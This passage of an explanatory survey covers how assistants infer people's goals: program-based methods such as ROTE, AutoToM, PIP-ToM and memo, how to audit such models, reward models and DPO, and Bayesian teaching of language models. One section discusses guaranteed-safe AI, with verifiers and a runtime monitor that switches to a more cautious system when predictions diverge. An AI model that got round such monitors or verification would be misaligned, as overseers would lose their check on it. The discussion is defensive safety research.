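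Suppose a commuter can cycle, take the bus or drive. On a dry Monday she cycles, on a rainy Tuesday she takes the bus, and on a dry Wednesday she cycles again. A language model might write:

```
def by_weather(day):
    return "bus" if day.raining else "bike"

def by_weekday(day):
    return "bus" if day.name == "Tuesday" else "bike"

def always_bike(day):
    return "bike"
```

Each program predicts exactly one action, so ROTE adds an error rate, ε. The predicted action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With ε = 0.1, a correct prediction has likelihood 0.9 and a wrong one 0.05. If the three programs start out equally likely, the posterior is as follows.

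| Program | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `by_weather` | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| `by_weekday` | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| `always_bike` | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.027 |

If it rains on Thursday, the weather program predicts the bus and the other two predict the bicycle. Averaging their predictions gives the bicycle a probability of 0.49, the bus 0.46 and the car 0.05. The observer has learned a lot about the commuter's habits but still can't tell whether she will cycle or take the bus in the rain.

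The error rate plays the role of α, but it is cruder than the softmax rule because it makes every departure from the routine equally likely, whether the commuter takes a slightly slower bus or drives to the wrong city.

The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world with ten hand-written routines, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. They compared it with AutoToM, with a language model that predicts the next action directly, and with a neural network trained to imitate past behaviour. ROTE was up to 50 percent more accurate than these alternatives. When simulated agents moved to a new map, ROTE reused the programs it had written and still did best, though less well than on the original map.

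Ten people then acted out the same routines, and 25 others watched the first 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as these onlookers overall, but did better on repetitive routines, such as "move in an L-shape", and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The experiment favoured ROTE in one respect, because the players had instructions to follow a routine. People pursuing their own goals may behave less regularly.

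The comparison with AutoToM also used small open language models, with at most 16 billion parameters. AutoToM relies on the language model for every probability, so ROTE's lead might be smaller with a better model. ROTE again predicted best in a more realistic household simulator, but the agents there were language models doing chores, and ROTE had to predict only which of 19 kinds of action came next.

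ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model has to write many programs. Rerunning those programs takes almost no computation, whereas AutoToM has to make new calls to the language model for each prediction. This made ROTE orders of magnitude faster on long sequences.

### How good are the language model's probabilities?

AutoToM is the most exposed of the three to errors in the language model's judgment, because the language model estimates every number in its calculation. But letting ordinary code do the arithmetic removes one source of error. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the posteriors two language models reported were consistently lower than those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. People's answers didn't match their own priors and likelihoods either.

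Consistent arithmetic doesn't help if the likelihoods themselves depend on irrelevant details. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* tested this by recasting its world of fruit containers as a film festival. Instead of choosing between a nearby box and a basket 50 steps away, a person chose between a film in 5 minutes and one in 90. The two worlds have the same logic, so a person who should open the nearby box should also choose the earlier film. But the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds was 0.48 for predicted actions, 0.78 for inferred beliefs and 0.18 for inferred desires. A planner with the same costs and rewards in both worlds would have given the same answers. AutoToM's main results used GPT-4o, so they may partly depend on whether a story is about fruit or films.

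Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, found a more basic problem: evidence the character never had can affect the inference. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with four versions, in which a character sees an object in one place and someone then moves it to one of two other places, with or without the character seeing. A character who doesn't see the move should still believe that the object is in its original place.

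AutoToM almost always located the object correctly, but it got only 57.5 percent of the characters' beliefs right, about the same as GPT-4o alone. It answered all four versions correctly in 18 percent of scenarios. AutoToM has a variable for what the character observed, but the language model that fills it in sometimes includes things the character couldn't have seen, as it did with Kofi's soup.

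Liao and colleagues built PIP-ToM, a system that keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did. It then multiplies the base model's score for each answer by more than 1 for evidence that supports the answer and by less than 1 for evidence against it. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM got all four versions right in 96 percent of scenarios. When the researchers removed the separate records, that figure fell to 12 percent, and every wrong answer about a hidden move named the object's real location. The researchers designed the test around the problem PIP-ToM solves, so its near-perfect score is less surprising than AutoToM's failure.

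They also ran these systems on three existing sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64 | 44 | 50 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81 | 83 | 73 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85 | 74 | 87 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 48 | 58 | 53 |
| AutoToM with Qwen3-VL-8B | 38 | 65 | 39 |

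GPT-5.4 alone beat AutoToM with GPT-4o on two of the three sets, so a better language model can make up for the missing structure. But adding PIP-ToM's structure still improved GPT-5.4's results by 9 to 22 points. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, AutoToM did worse than the language model alone on two sets, so explicit structure can make results worse if the model filling it in is weak. On Hi-ToM, which asks what one character thinks another believes, AutoToM also used 225,000 tokens per question with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 12,000 with GPT-4o.

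These accuracy scores show how often the most probable answer was right, but an assistant also needs to know how far to trust the probability. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustments are heuristic and that the resulting probabilities needn't be calibrated. Suppose two answers each have a score of 0.2, and the evidence for one multiplies its score by 3. The scores become 0.6 and 0.2, which gives the first answer a probability of 0.75. Raising the multiplier to the power 0.75 or 1.25 would change that probability to 0.70 or 0.80. The researchers varied the strength of their adjustments in this way, and average accuracy changed by at most 2 points. This suggests that the answers are fairly robust, but it is little evidence that answers given a probability of 0.75 are right three times in four.

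Alternatively, the language model can translate the story and ordinary code can check the consequences. PDDL-Mind, another 2026 system in the comparison, turns a story into states and actions, checks each change against fixed rules, and records who saw or heard what. With GPT-4o it scored 88 percent on both MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA, better than AutoToM. The building robot of Mangalindan and colleagues instead uses a language model both to predict a person's actions and to grade the predictions. If the model interprets the task wrongly, its grades may repeat the error.

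### Programs that nobody wrote

All three systems produce something a person can read. Anyone who knows a little Python can see that `by_weather` ignores the day of the week. If the language model had never written `by_weekday`, the remaining code would look just as clear, but the posterior for `by_weather` would be 0.95 instead of 0.49, and the predicted chance of the bus on a rainy Thursday would be 0.86 instead of 0.46.

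The block-word puzzle had the same difficulty, but there a researcher could compare the guesses with a dictionary of 807 words, whereas nobody can list every program that describes a commute. AutoToM also drops unlikely values before the final calculation, so an inspector would have to see those too. The usual tests reveal little about this, because most of their questions list possible answers, including the right one.

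Looking at the raw likelihoods can expose some bad sets of programs. Suppose the language model wrote only `always_bike` and a program that always predicts the car. The posterior for `always_bike` would be 0.997, but only because the other program fits much worse. The likelihood of `always_bike` is 0.041, only slightly higher than the 0.037 that choosing at random among three options would give. This check wouldn't reveal that `by_weekday` was missing, though, because `by_weather` already fits all three days.

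Generating more programs helps if the language model can generate the right one. In the grid world, replacing poor programs with new ones improved ROTE's early predictions when it started with only a few programs, and made less difference when it started with many. This suggests that the language model covered these ten routines well, but it is weaker evidence that it would cover an unusual one. If no program has the commuter taking her daughter to school by bus on Tuesdays, a person can add one in a few seconds, but only if they know about the school run.

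### A routine is not a goal

Even the right routine leaves out why the commuter follows it. She may take the bus in the rain because she hates getting wet, because she carries a laptop or because she is afraid of slipping. `by_weather` returns "bus" in all three cases, though a rain jacket would help only with getting wet and a waterproof bag only with protecting the laptop. The program also doesn't cover a colleague offering her a lift. A goal model with utilities for staying dry, protecting the laptop and avoiding accidents could predict which offers she would accept under each explanation.

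A routine that predicts a cigarette after every coffee may describe Fred the smoker very well. Because it contains no preferences, it avoids one mistake of a simple goal model, which is to conclude that he prefers smoking. But it also doesn't help an assistant decide whether to buy him cigarettes.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* acknowledges that ROTE predicts only actions. It suggests that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, then inferring someone's program means inferring their beliefs, but it leaves testing this idea to later work. Even if that is right about beliefs, inferring the program doesn't establish what the person values, as the commuter's three reasons show.

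Routines and goals aren't sharply distinct, since a Python program can include a planner. Some of the ten hand-written routines search for the shortest path to a coloured block, and a reader could easily recognise the block as the goal. But ROTE favours short programs that run quickly, and these are more likely to use simple rules than search. When the researchers required its programs to follow a strict sequence of stages, predictions in the household simulator became much worse. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

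## What an auditor can check and what stays hidden

A reader who sees only `by_weather` can't tell that the language model failed to write `by_weekday`. Other errors are just as hard to see in the code, whether a person or a language model wrote it, but an auditor can find some of them by running the program.

### An audit in five steps

An auditor of the café program first reads its assumptions: two hypotheses with equal priors, a cost of 1 per step and an α of 1. This lets the auditor catch assumptions that are plainly wrong, such as a negative α or a list of restaurants that leaves out the noodle shop next door.

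The auditor then runs the program without an observation, so that it draws tastes from the prior and simulates what people with those tastes would do. This catches assumptions that look reasonable separately but have absurd consequences together. Suppose someone reuses the program on a longer street, where the donut shop is one step away and the café is ten. A person who prefers the café now gets 3 − 10 = −7 from going there and 0 from the donut shop, and will choose the café about once in 1,100 trips. The code looks as sensible as before, but this result suggests that the penalty per step is too high.

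Next, the auditor queries the posterior in cases where the right answer is known. Simulated people are useful here because the program records what each of them wanted. On the original street, 94 percent of the simulated walkers who go to the café prefer it, so the program should return 0.94 for anyone who goes there. If it returns 0.99, the inference code has a bug or its approximation is too rough. But a correct answer doesn't show that the assumptions fit real people, because the same assumptions produced the simulated walkers.

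The fourth step is to change or remove one part and run the inference again. For the three outings past the donut shop, setting the discount parameter k to zero reversed the inferred preference, so an auditor would want independent evidence that this person discounts the future. This test can also expose code that has no effect. If doubling the cost of a step never changes any answer, the planner may not be using that cost.

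Only the last step, testing predictions on new behaviour, compares the program with a real person. It catches misspecification if the new behaviour differs enough from the old. For example, if a walker hates the café's food but goes there to meet a friend, a program that attributes the visits to the food will predict them correctly until the friend changes jobs. Predictions about changed circumstances are therefore a better test than predictions about another ordinary day. But even perfect predictions can leave a person's values uncertain, as the example of the mirror-image walker showed.

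### Zoe looks for Ali

Suppose Ali is in one of two bars, each equally likely, and Zoe wants to find him. She doesn't know which bar he chose, so her chance of meeting him is 0.5 wherever she goes. Meeting him is worth 10 to her, and α is 1. A programmer might naturally write this in WebPPL:

```
var ali = uniformDraw(bars)
var zoe = uniformDraw(bars)
factor(zoe == ali ? 10 : 0)
return zoe == ali
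```

The example simplifies one in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, a 2026 paper by Kartik Chandra and colleagues. The program draws a bar for each person, and the `factor` line weights the four possible combinations of bars, although it looks like the softmax rule applied only to Zoe's choice. Each of the two combinations in which Zoe and Ali meet gets a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, and each of the two in which they miss each other gets a weight of 1. The program therefore returns a probability of about 22,026 / 22,027, which is above 0.9999, that they meet.

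The error arises because `factor` changes the weight of a whole run, and each run includes both Zoe's choice of bar and Ali's. WebPPL has no way to mark that Zoe controls only her own choice. Using `factor` to represent her wish to meet Ali therefore raises the probability of every run in which they choose the same bar, as if her choice could influence his.

A correct program first works out the average result of going to each bar:

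```
factor(10 * chanceAliIsAt(zoe))
```

Each bar now has an expected utility of 5, so Zoe picks each half the time. If the program then draws Ali's bar separately, they meet with probability 0.5.

An auditor could easily miss the mistake in the faulty version, because the program correctly sends Zoe to each bar half the time. The mistake shows only in how often she and Ali meet. It is easier to see if Ali is in the first bar with probability 0.8. Zoe's expected utility is then 8 for the first bar and 2 for the second, so she should go to the first 99.8 percent of the time, but the faulty program sends her there only 80 percent of the time.

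The same mistake can distort an inference about what Zoe wants. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to be looking for Ali or to be choosing a bar at random because she has no interest in him. The observer then sees her go to the second bar, where Ali probably isn't. The probability that she is looking for him should fall to 0.005, but an observer who used the faulty program to predict her choices would put it at 0.29.

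In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum describe a version in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. The natural WebPPL program for this version gives a zero probability that they meet, even though Zoe doesn't know where Ali is. They call this kind of bug "perpetration confusion", because the program confuses which person controls which choice, and report that even experienced programmers often make it.

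### How memo rejects the mistake

The memo language, whose speed came up earlier, also makes this error harder to write. In memo, every choice belongs to a named agent. The search for Ali looks like this:

```
zoe: thinks[
  ali: chooses(a in Bars, wpp=1)
]
zoe: chooses(z in Bars,
             wpp=exp(E[10 if z == ali.a else 0]))
```

`wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to", so `wpp=1` makes all the bars equally likely. The `thinks` block contains Zoe's idea of what Ali will do, which memo keeps separate from what he really does. In the last statement, `z` is the bar Zoe is considering and `ali.a` is the bar she imagines Ali choosing. `E[...]` averages over everything Zoe is unsure about, which gives 5 for each bar.

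The corresponding mistake in memo is to leave out `E[...]`. Zoe's choice would then depend directly on which bar Ali is in, and she doesn't know that. The compiler, which translates the program into a form the computer can run, lets an agent's choice depend only on what that agent knows, so it rejects the program with an error message before producing any answer. Chandra and colleagues describe the rejected program as a model of clairvoyance.

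A programmer could wrongly get past this error by adding the line `zoe: knows(ali.a)`, which gives Zoe access to Ali's real choice if that choice appears earlier in the program. The compiler will then accept her choice without the average, and the probability that they meet goes back above 0.9999. That probability is right if Ali has posted his location online and Zoe has seen it, but the compiler can't check whether she has. An auditor can still find the assumption that Zoe knows where Ali is, because it is on a line of its own, whereas the faulty WebPPL program has no such line.

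### An assistant that treats its own inaction as evidence

Assistants can make a different silent error. CLIPS, which follows requests in gem mazes, models the player as having a joint plan for both the player and the robot. Tan and colleagues point out that if the robot treats its own moves as evidence about that plan, it may infer from its own inaction that the player has a goal that requires no help.

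Suppose the player wants either the yellow gem, which is out of reach unless the robot brings a key, or the blue gem, which the player can get alone. Each of the player's moves has a likelihood of 0.6 if the goal is yellow and 0.3 if it is blue. The robot is waiting until it is more certain. In a joint plan for the yellow gem the robot would probably be fetching the key, so waiting has a likelihood of only 0.1, while in a plan for the blue gem it has a likelihood of 0.9. These numbers are illustrative. The faulty update is:

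new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × P(player's move | goal) × P(robot's move | goal)

The corrected update leaves out the last term:

new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × P(player's move | goal)

| Turns the robot has waited | Probability of yellow, faulty update | Probability of yellow, corrected update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The player's moves favour the yellow gem throughout, but the faulty robot becomes almost certain that it isn't needed. This gives it more reason to keep waiting, and its certainty grows as it waits.

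The robot's moves are not evidence of what the player wants, because the robot chose them itself. Tan and colleagues write this as do(robot's move), a notation from the study of causation for an action imposed from outside the model. The robot's moves matter only because they change the maze. If the robot unlocks a door, the likelihood of the player's next move has to account for the open door.

Reading the code may not reveal this error, because the faulty formula is correct for a bystander, who should learn from both people's moves when watching them carry out a shared plan. According to Tan and colleagues, earlier work on cooperation applied the bystander's formula to the participants as well, so an auditor might recognise it from a published paper. A simple simulation is more reliable. The auditor makes the robot wait while the player does something equally likely under both goals. The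 probabilities should stay at 0.50, but under the faulty update, yellow drops to 0.10 after one turn.

A programming language can't ban the faulty formula outright, because programmers need it to model bystanders. So the auditor has to know whether the program models someone watching the plan or someone taking part in it.

### A programming language as a theory of mind

An auditor can check a rule in memo's compiler once and rely on it in every memo program. This is one practical consequence of a broader claim in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, which argues that a language like memo is itself a formal theory of mind. A program about food trucks models one situation, just as a circuit diagram describes one circuit, so neither is a general theory. On this view, the language is what programs about different people and situations have in common. Its vocabulary (`thinks`,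 `knows`, `wants`, `chooses`) defines the kinds of mental states there are, and its compiler rejects combinations that make no sense.

Chandra and colleagues illustrate the claim by removing `thinks` and `observes` from memo and comparing the result, which they call memo-junior, with the theory of mind of a three-year-old. In a classic experiment, a child discovers that a candy box contains a pencil and then predicts what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds tend to say a pencil. A program in the full language can represent the friend's false belief, so it predicts candy. In memo-junior, the closest available program uses `knows`, which gives the friend access to the real contents, so it predicts a pencil.

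This shows that small changes to a language can make it express different theories of mind. It is weaker evidence that children's minds work this way, because the researchers removed exactly the terms needed to represent false beliefs. They present memo as one candidate theory among many, and they leave open whether knowledge about personality, relationships or hunger belongs in a theory of mind.

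An auditor needs to know what the memo language leaves to the programmer. The compiler handles Bayesian updating and keeps track of who knows what. The programmer supplies information about walls, distances, prices and what a particular person enjoys, often in ordinary Python code that memo's rules about agents don't cover.

One of the paper's examples shows how much this leaves unchecked. Travis lives in San Diego and is going to visit his friend Rachel, who attends one of nine University of California campuses. He looks up which one and buys a plane ticket. Does he think she studies at Irvine? Chandra and colleagues gave this question to the language model DeepSeek v4, along with memo's manual, and it wrote a program to answer it. The program gives every campus the same prior and includes a table of utilities for driving, taking the train and flying to each. Three of its rows are:

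| Campus | Drive | Train | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Merced | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With α = 1, the full table gives Irvine a posterior probability of 0.0006, because hardly anyone would fly there from San Diego. If the language model had mistakenly put the plane values in the first column and the driving values in the last, the program would still compile, but the probability of Irvine would rise to 0.19. The compiler can check that Travis's choice depends only on things he knows, but not whether the table correctly makes flying to Irvine a bad option.

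An auditor should check the priors just as carefully. Equal priors treat a small campus as if it had as many students as a large one, and an auditor could base them on enrolment figures instead. The utilities are harder to replace, but an auditor could at least vary them and see whether the answer changes.

### What stays hidden

If DeepSeek had left Merced out of the table of campuses, the program would still have run, with no sign that anything was missing. It would have divided Merced's posterior probability, which is 0.18 with the full table, among the other campuses. An auditor can catch such an omission by comparing the table with the university's website. No comparable list exists for the reasons someone might visit a friend, and the program cannot represent a Travis who hates driving or has a free ticket.

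Approximation error is easier to deal with. Tan and colleagues checked every goal in their experiments to avoid random variation from sampling. If the modeller has reduced a continuous quantity such as α to a few values, an auditor can add more values and see whether the posterior changes, as long as the larger calculation isn't too slow.

How hard it is to check a language model's contribution depends on when the program uses the model. The table for Travis stays in the code, where anyone can dispute a number. When a language model supplies likelihoods while the program runs, as in CLIPS, an auditor can check only the sentences or actions they think to try.

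Length also makes programs harder to inspect. According to Chandra and colleagues, models that combine reasoning about minds with reasoning about physical objects typically run to thousands of lines, with the two kinds of code mixed together. They wrote a much shorter model, in which an onlooker sees someone jump and infers a hidden wall. The code about minds is written in memo, and a separate physics engine simulates the jump. Separating the two makes the code about minds easier to read, but the auditor has to trust the physics engine and memo's compiler. Updates sometimes reorganise the compiler's internals without users noticing, so a careful auditor would record which version produced a result and rerun known cases after each update.

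Mathematical proofs could help auditors check long programs. Zhang and Amin (2022), in *Reasoning about “Reasoning about Reasoning”*, define precisely what a program means when it contains one inference inside another, as every program for goal inference in this style does. Their definition provides a basis for proving that two such programs are equivalent, which would let an auditor inspect a short, clear version in place of a faster one. The proof would not reveal a wrong assumption about people that both versions share.

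There seems to be no published study in which people audited one of these models, though a hard-to-find one may exist. Experiments on inverse planning mostly compare a program's inferences with those of onlookers, who never see the code. Researchers could test auditing directly by giving auditors programs with known faults, such as Zoe's influence over Ali or a table with its columns reversed, and counting how many faults they find. They should also include programs without faults, to see how often auditors object to something correct.

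Nobody seems to have measured how well auditors can check these programs, so for now we can say only that they are auditable in principle. Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt audits that rely on reading alone. Chandra and colleagues developed memo partly because programmers find it confusing to write code about people thinking about other people's thoughts, and auditors would presumably find such code confusing to read.

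### Guarantees that depend on a model of a person

Some researchers want to go beyond audits and prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in critical settings should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, much as aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict safety standards. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

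Probabilistic programs are a natural candidate for the world model because they can represent uncertainty and people can read them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of the code, which human experts would then audit in full. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the guarantee holds in every possible world). Programs that experts have fully audited are at level 3, while a neural network simulator whose workings are hidden is at level 1.

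Proofs could also rule out some errors that are hard to catch in an audit. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, calls for methods to prove that a probabilistic program ran inference correctly on the specified data, and that the probability of bad outcomes is below a set limit. Such proofs would establish whether an approximation is good enough.

However, a guarantee holds in the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 500 steps, this lower bound is only 0.61.

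People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Where an accurate model isn't available, they propose that the world model list the ways a person might behave, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the system against each one.

The maze with two red doors shows what this would mean for an assistant. Door 2 was on the quickest route to the blue gem but put the green gem out of reach, while door 3 led to both. Suppose the safety specification forbids the robot to put any gem the player might want out of reach. The robot must then unlock door 3, and a verifier can check this from the rules of the maze without inferring anything about the player. If the player wants the blue gem, the plan through door 3 has a cost 2 higher than the plan through door 2. But if no door led to both gems, the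 robot couldn't unlock any door until it had ruled out one of the gems as the player's goal, which would require a model of the player.

The verifier could similarly let α range from 0.1 to 1, which would put the probability that the walker prefers the café between 0.55 and 0.94. An assistant that must be at least 75 percent sure before bringing café food would then have to ask. Ranges like these make an assistant more cautious, but someone still has to defend their limits.

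Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who works on automated testing, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

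That reply is right about assumptions in general, but making an assumption explicit doesn't test it. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, suggests a further safeguard in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A monitor would compare what happens with the world model's predictions, and switch to a more cautious system if the two diverge. This would run the last step of the audit continuously. It would work well for an electricity grid, where dangerous errors in the model are likely to show up in the measurements, but less well for Fred. If an assistant wrongly believes he wants to smoke, its predictions will still come true every day.

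Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out across a large group. A commenter asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is certain to include everything a person might do. A model in which people might do anything would meet that requirement, but it would also prevent an assistant from doing much.

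Dalrymple and colleagues also see problems with learning the safety specification from people's behaviour. They cite work on identifiability and misspecification, some of it by Skalse and Abate, who also co-wrote the proposal. Ammann's answer is to specify only which situations the system must avoid, instead of everything people want. In the maze, for example, "don't put a gem out of reach" is much easier to write down than a full account of the player's preferences.

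The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop guarantees of this kind, but its programme has since moved further from modelling individuals. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a team to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose system, but it cancelled that part, explaining that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon through ordinary AI progress (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme narrowed its focus in May 2026 to mathematical tools and cybersecurity. ARIA lists secure software, energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible applications, none of which requires a system to infer what a particular person wants.

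Tan Zhi-Xuan, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, presented inverse planning to a seminar on guaranteed safe AI as a way to build assistants that infer goals reliably. The abstract of that talk, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, promises much higher success rates than language models achieve alone, but it doesn't state a guarantee. For a small maze, a verifier could check every case and prove one, for example that the robot blocks the player's route less than 1 percent of the time if the player wants one of the four gems and chooses by softmax with an α above 0.5. Better automated provers would make such proofs easier, but they can't establish that a real player meets those conditions.

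## Comparison with preferences learned by neural networks

The guarantee for the gem maze depended on an α that anyone can find in the code and dispute. Companies that build chatbots usually learn preferences by training a neural network on people's choices between answers instead. Nobody writes goals, beliefs or a planner into that network, but the training method still assumes that people choose according to the same softmax rule.

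### The softmax rule inside a reward model

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r, for the answer. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the two rewards into the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. This is the softmax rule for two options, as a line of algebra shows:

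exp(α × U(A)) / (exp(α × U(A)) + exp(α × U(B))) = σ(α × (U(A) − U(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the left side by exp(α × U(A)) gives the right side. With α = 1 and utility renamed reward, the right side is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the walker who prefers the café, going there is worth 1 more than stopping for a donut, so the formula gives σ(1) = 0.73, the same probability as before.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the usual training procedure. The network scores the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and the loss for that pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the pairs. Developers can then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly.

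A reward model also contains a one-line model of the person, which developers seldom examine. Fixing α at 1 does little harm in itself, because the network can rescale the rewards to fit the data. Assuming that everyone has the same α and the same rewards matters more. If every person picks A over B 70 percent of the time, the fitted gap between the two rewards is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The gap is the same if 70 percent of people always pick A and 30 percent always pick B, even though people in the first group are unsure and people in the second disagree firmly with each other.

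The formula also treats every mistake as random. If people choose long answers because they mistake length for thoroughness, the network will learn that they value length, much as the softmax observer concluded that Fred values cigarettes. More comparisons won't fix this identifiability problem, because people who really valued length would make the same choices.

Even when people choose exactly what they want, it may be unclear why they want it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible if the network represents both features. A probabilistic program would have a prior over reasons, and someone could object to that prior.

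*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, and the change in an answer's probability takes the place of its reward:

implied reward = c × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The constant c controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. If c is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A while halving that of B, the implied gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.53. DPO keeps the same one-line model of the person but leaves less to inspect because it has no separate reward model. Oprea and Bâra point out that developers can audit a separate reward model independently of the chatbot or reuse it to rank answers.

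### Inferring a traveller's tastes

CLIPS inferred players' goals far better than GPT-4V, but GPT-4V had not been trained on the task. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by training the networks.

In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learns which one the traveller chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the traveller may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or not care, which gives 624 possible travellers. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

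The explicit method is an exact Bayesian assistant that gives all 624 sets of tastes equal prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. Qiu and colleagues compared it with language models without extra training and with small models that they trained further. Some of the small models were trained on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, and others on conversations containing the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong ones. Both training sets had ten conversations per traveller. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations; random guessing would score 33%.

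| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the exact assistant | 57 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no extra training | 45 | 51 |
| People (48 of the travellers) | 39 | 47 |

Without extra training, most of the models barely improved after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five helped much. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models tested are old now, and the study didn't include models trained to reason at length,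 so current ones may need less help.

The exact assistant makes mistakes, yet it works better as a teacher than one that is always right, probably because the right answer often can't be worked out from what the assistant has seen. Suppose that after one round, 60 percent of the travellers who fit the evidence would take flight 1 and 40 percent would take flight 2. The exact assistant recommends flight 1 every time. A teacher that is always right recommends flight 1 in some conversations and flight 2 in others, and nothing in the evidence explains the difference. With enough examples the network could learn the same rule from either teacher, but the exact assistant's recommendations are less noisy. DPO gave similar results to ordinary training on the same material.

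Unlike the exact assistant, the trained networks could also be used for other tasks. After Gemma was trained on flight examples from the exact assistant, its final score for recommending hotels rose from 37 to 66 percent. In a web shop with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size, its score rose from 54 to 73 percent. Qiu and colleagues didn't build an exact assistant for the shop because the range of possible wishes is too large to write down easily. Training a network directly on shopping data worked better, but such data can be hard to get.

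The researchers then had 500 people state their preferences and choose flights. Every assistant did worse with these people than with simulated travellers, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The networks trained on the exact assistant now did better than the exact assistant. Untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, since many people want a cheap flight, but they didn't improve from round to round.

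This result favours the networks, but only over a Bayesian program with a poor model of human error. The exact assistant judges each set of tastes by whether it is compatible with the traveller's choice, so it makes little allowance for mistakes. A softmax observer would allow for them. The result doesn't show that a network would outperform a program with a good model of human error.

### How Bayesian the trained networks are

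A network could give the same recommendations as the exact assistant without representing anything like that assistant's beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the two trained versions of Gemma to check whether they represent such beliefs.

The version trained on the exact assistant agreed with its recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on right answers. When the first version disagreed, its errors were usually sensible, and it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the assistant's second choice and 17 percent to its last.

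The researchers then used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a belief from the network's internal activity. Probes recovered the exact assistant's beliefs about a traveller's tastes from the middle layers of both trained versions, but more accurately from the one trained on the assistant. Probes recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

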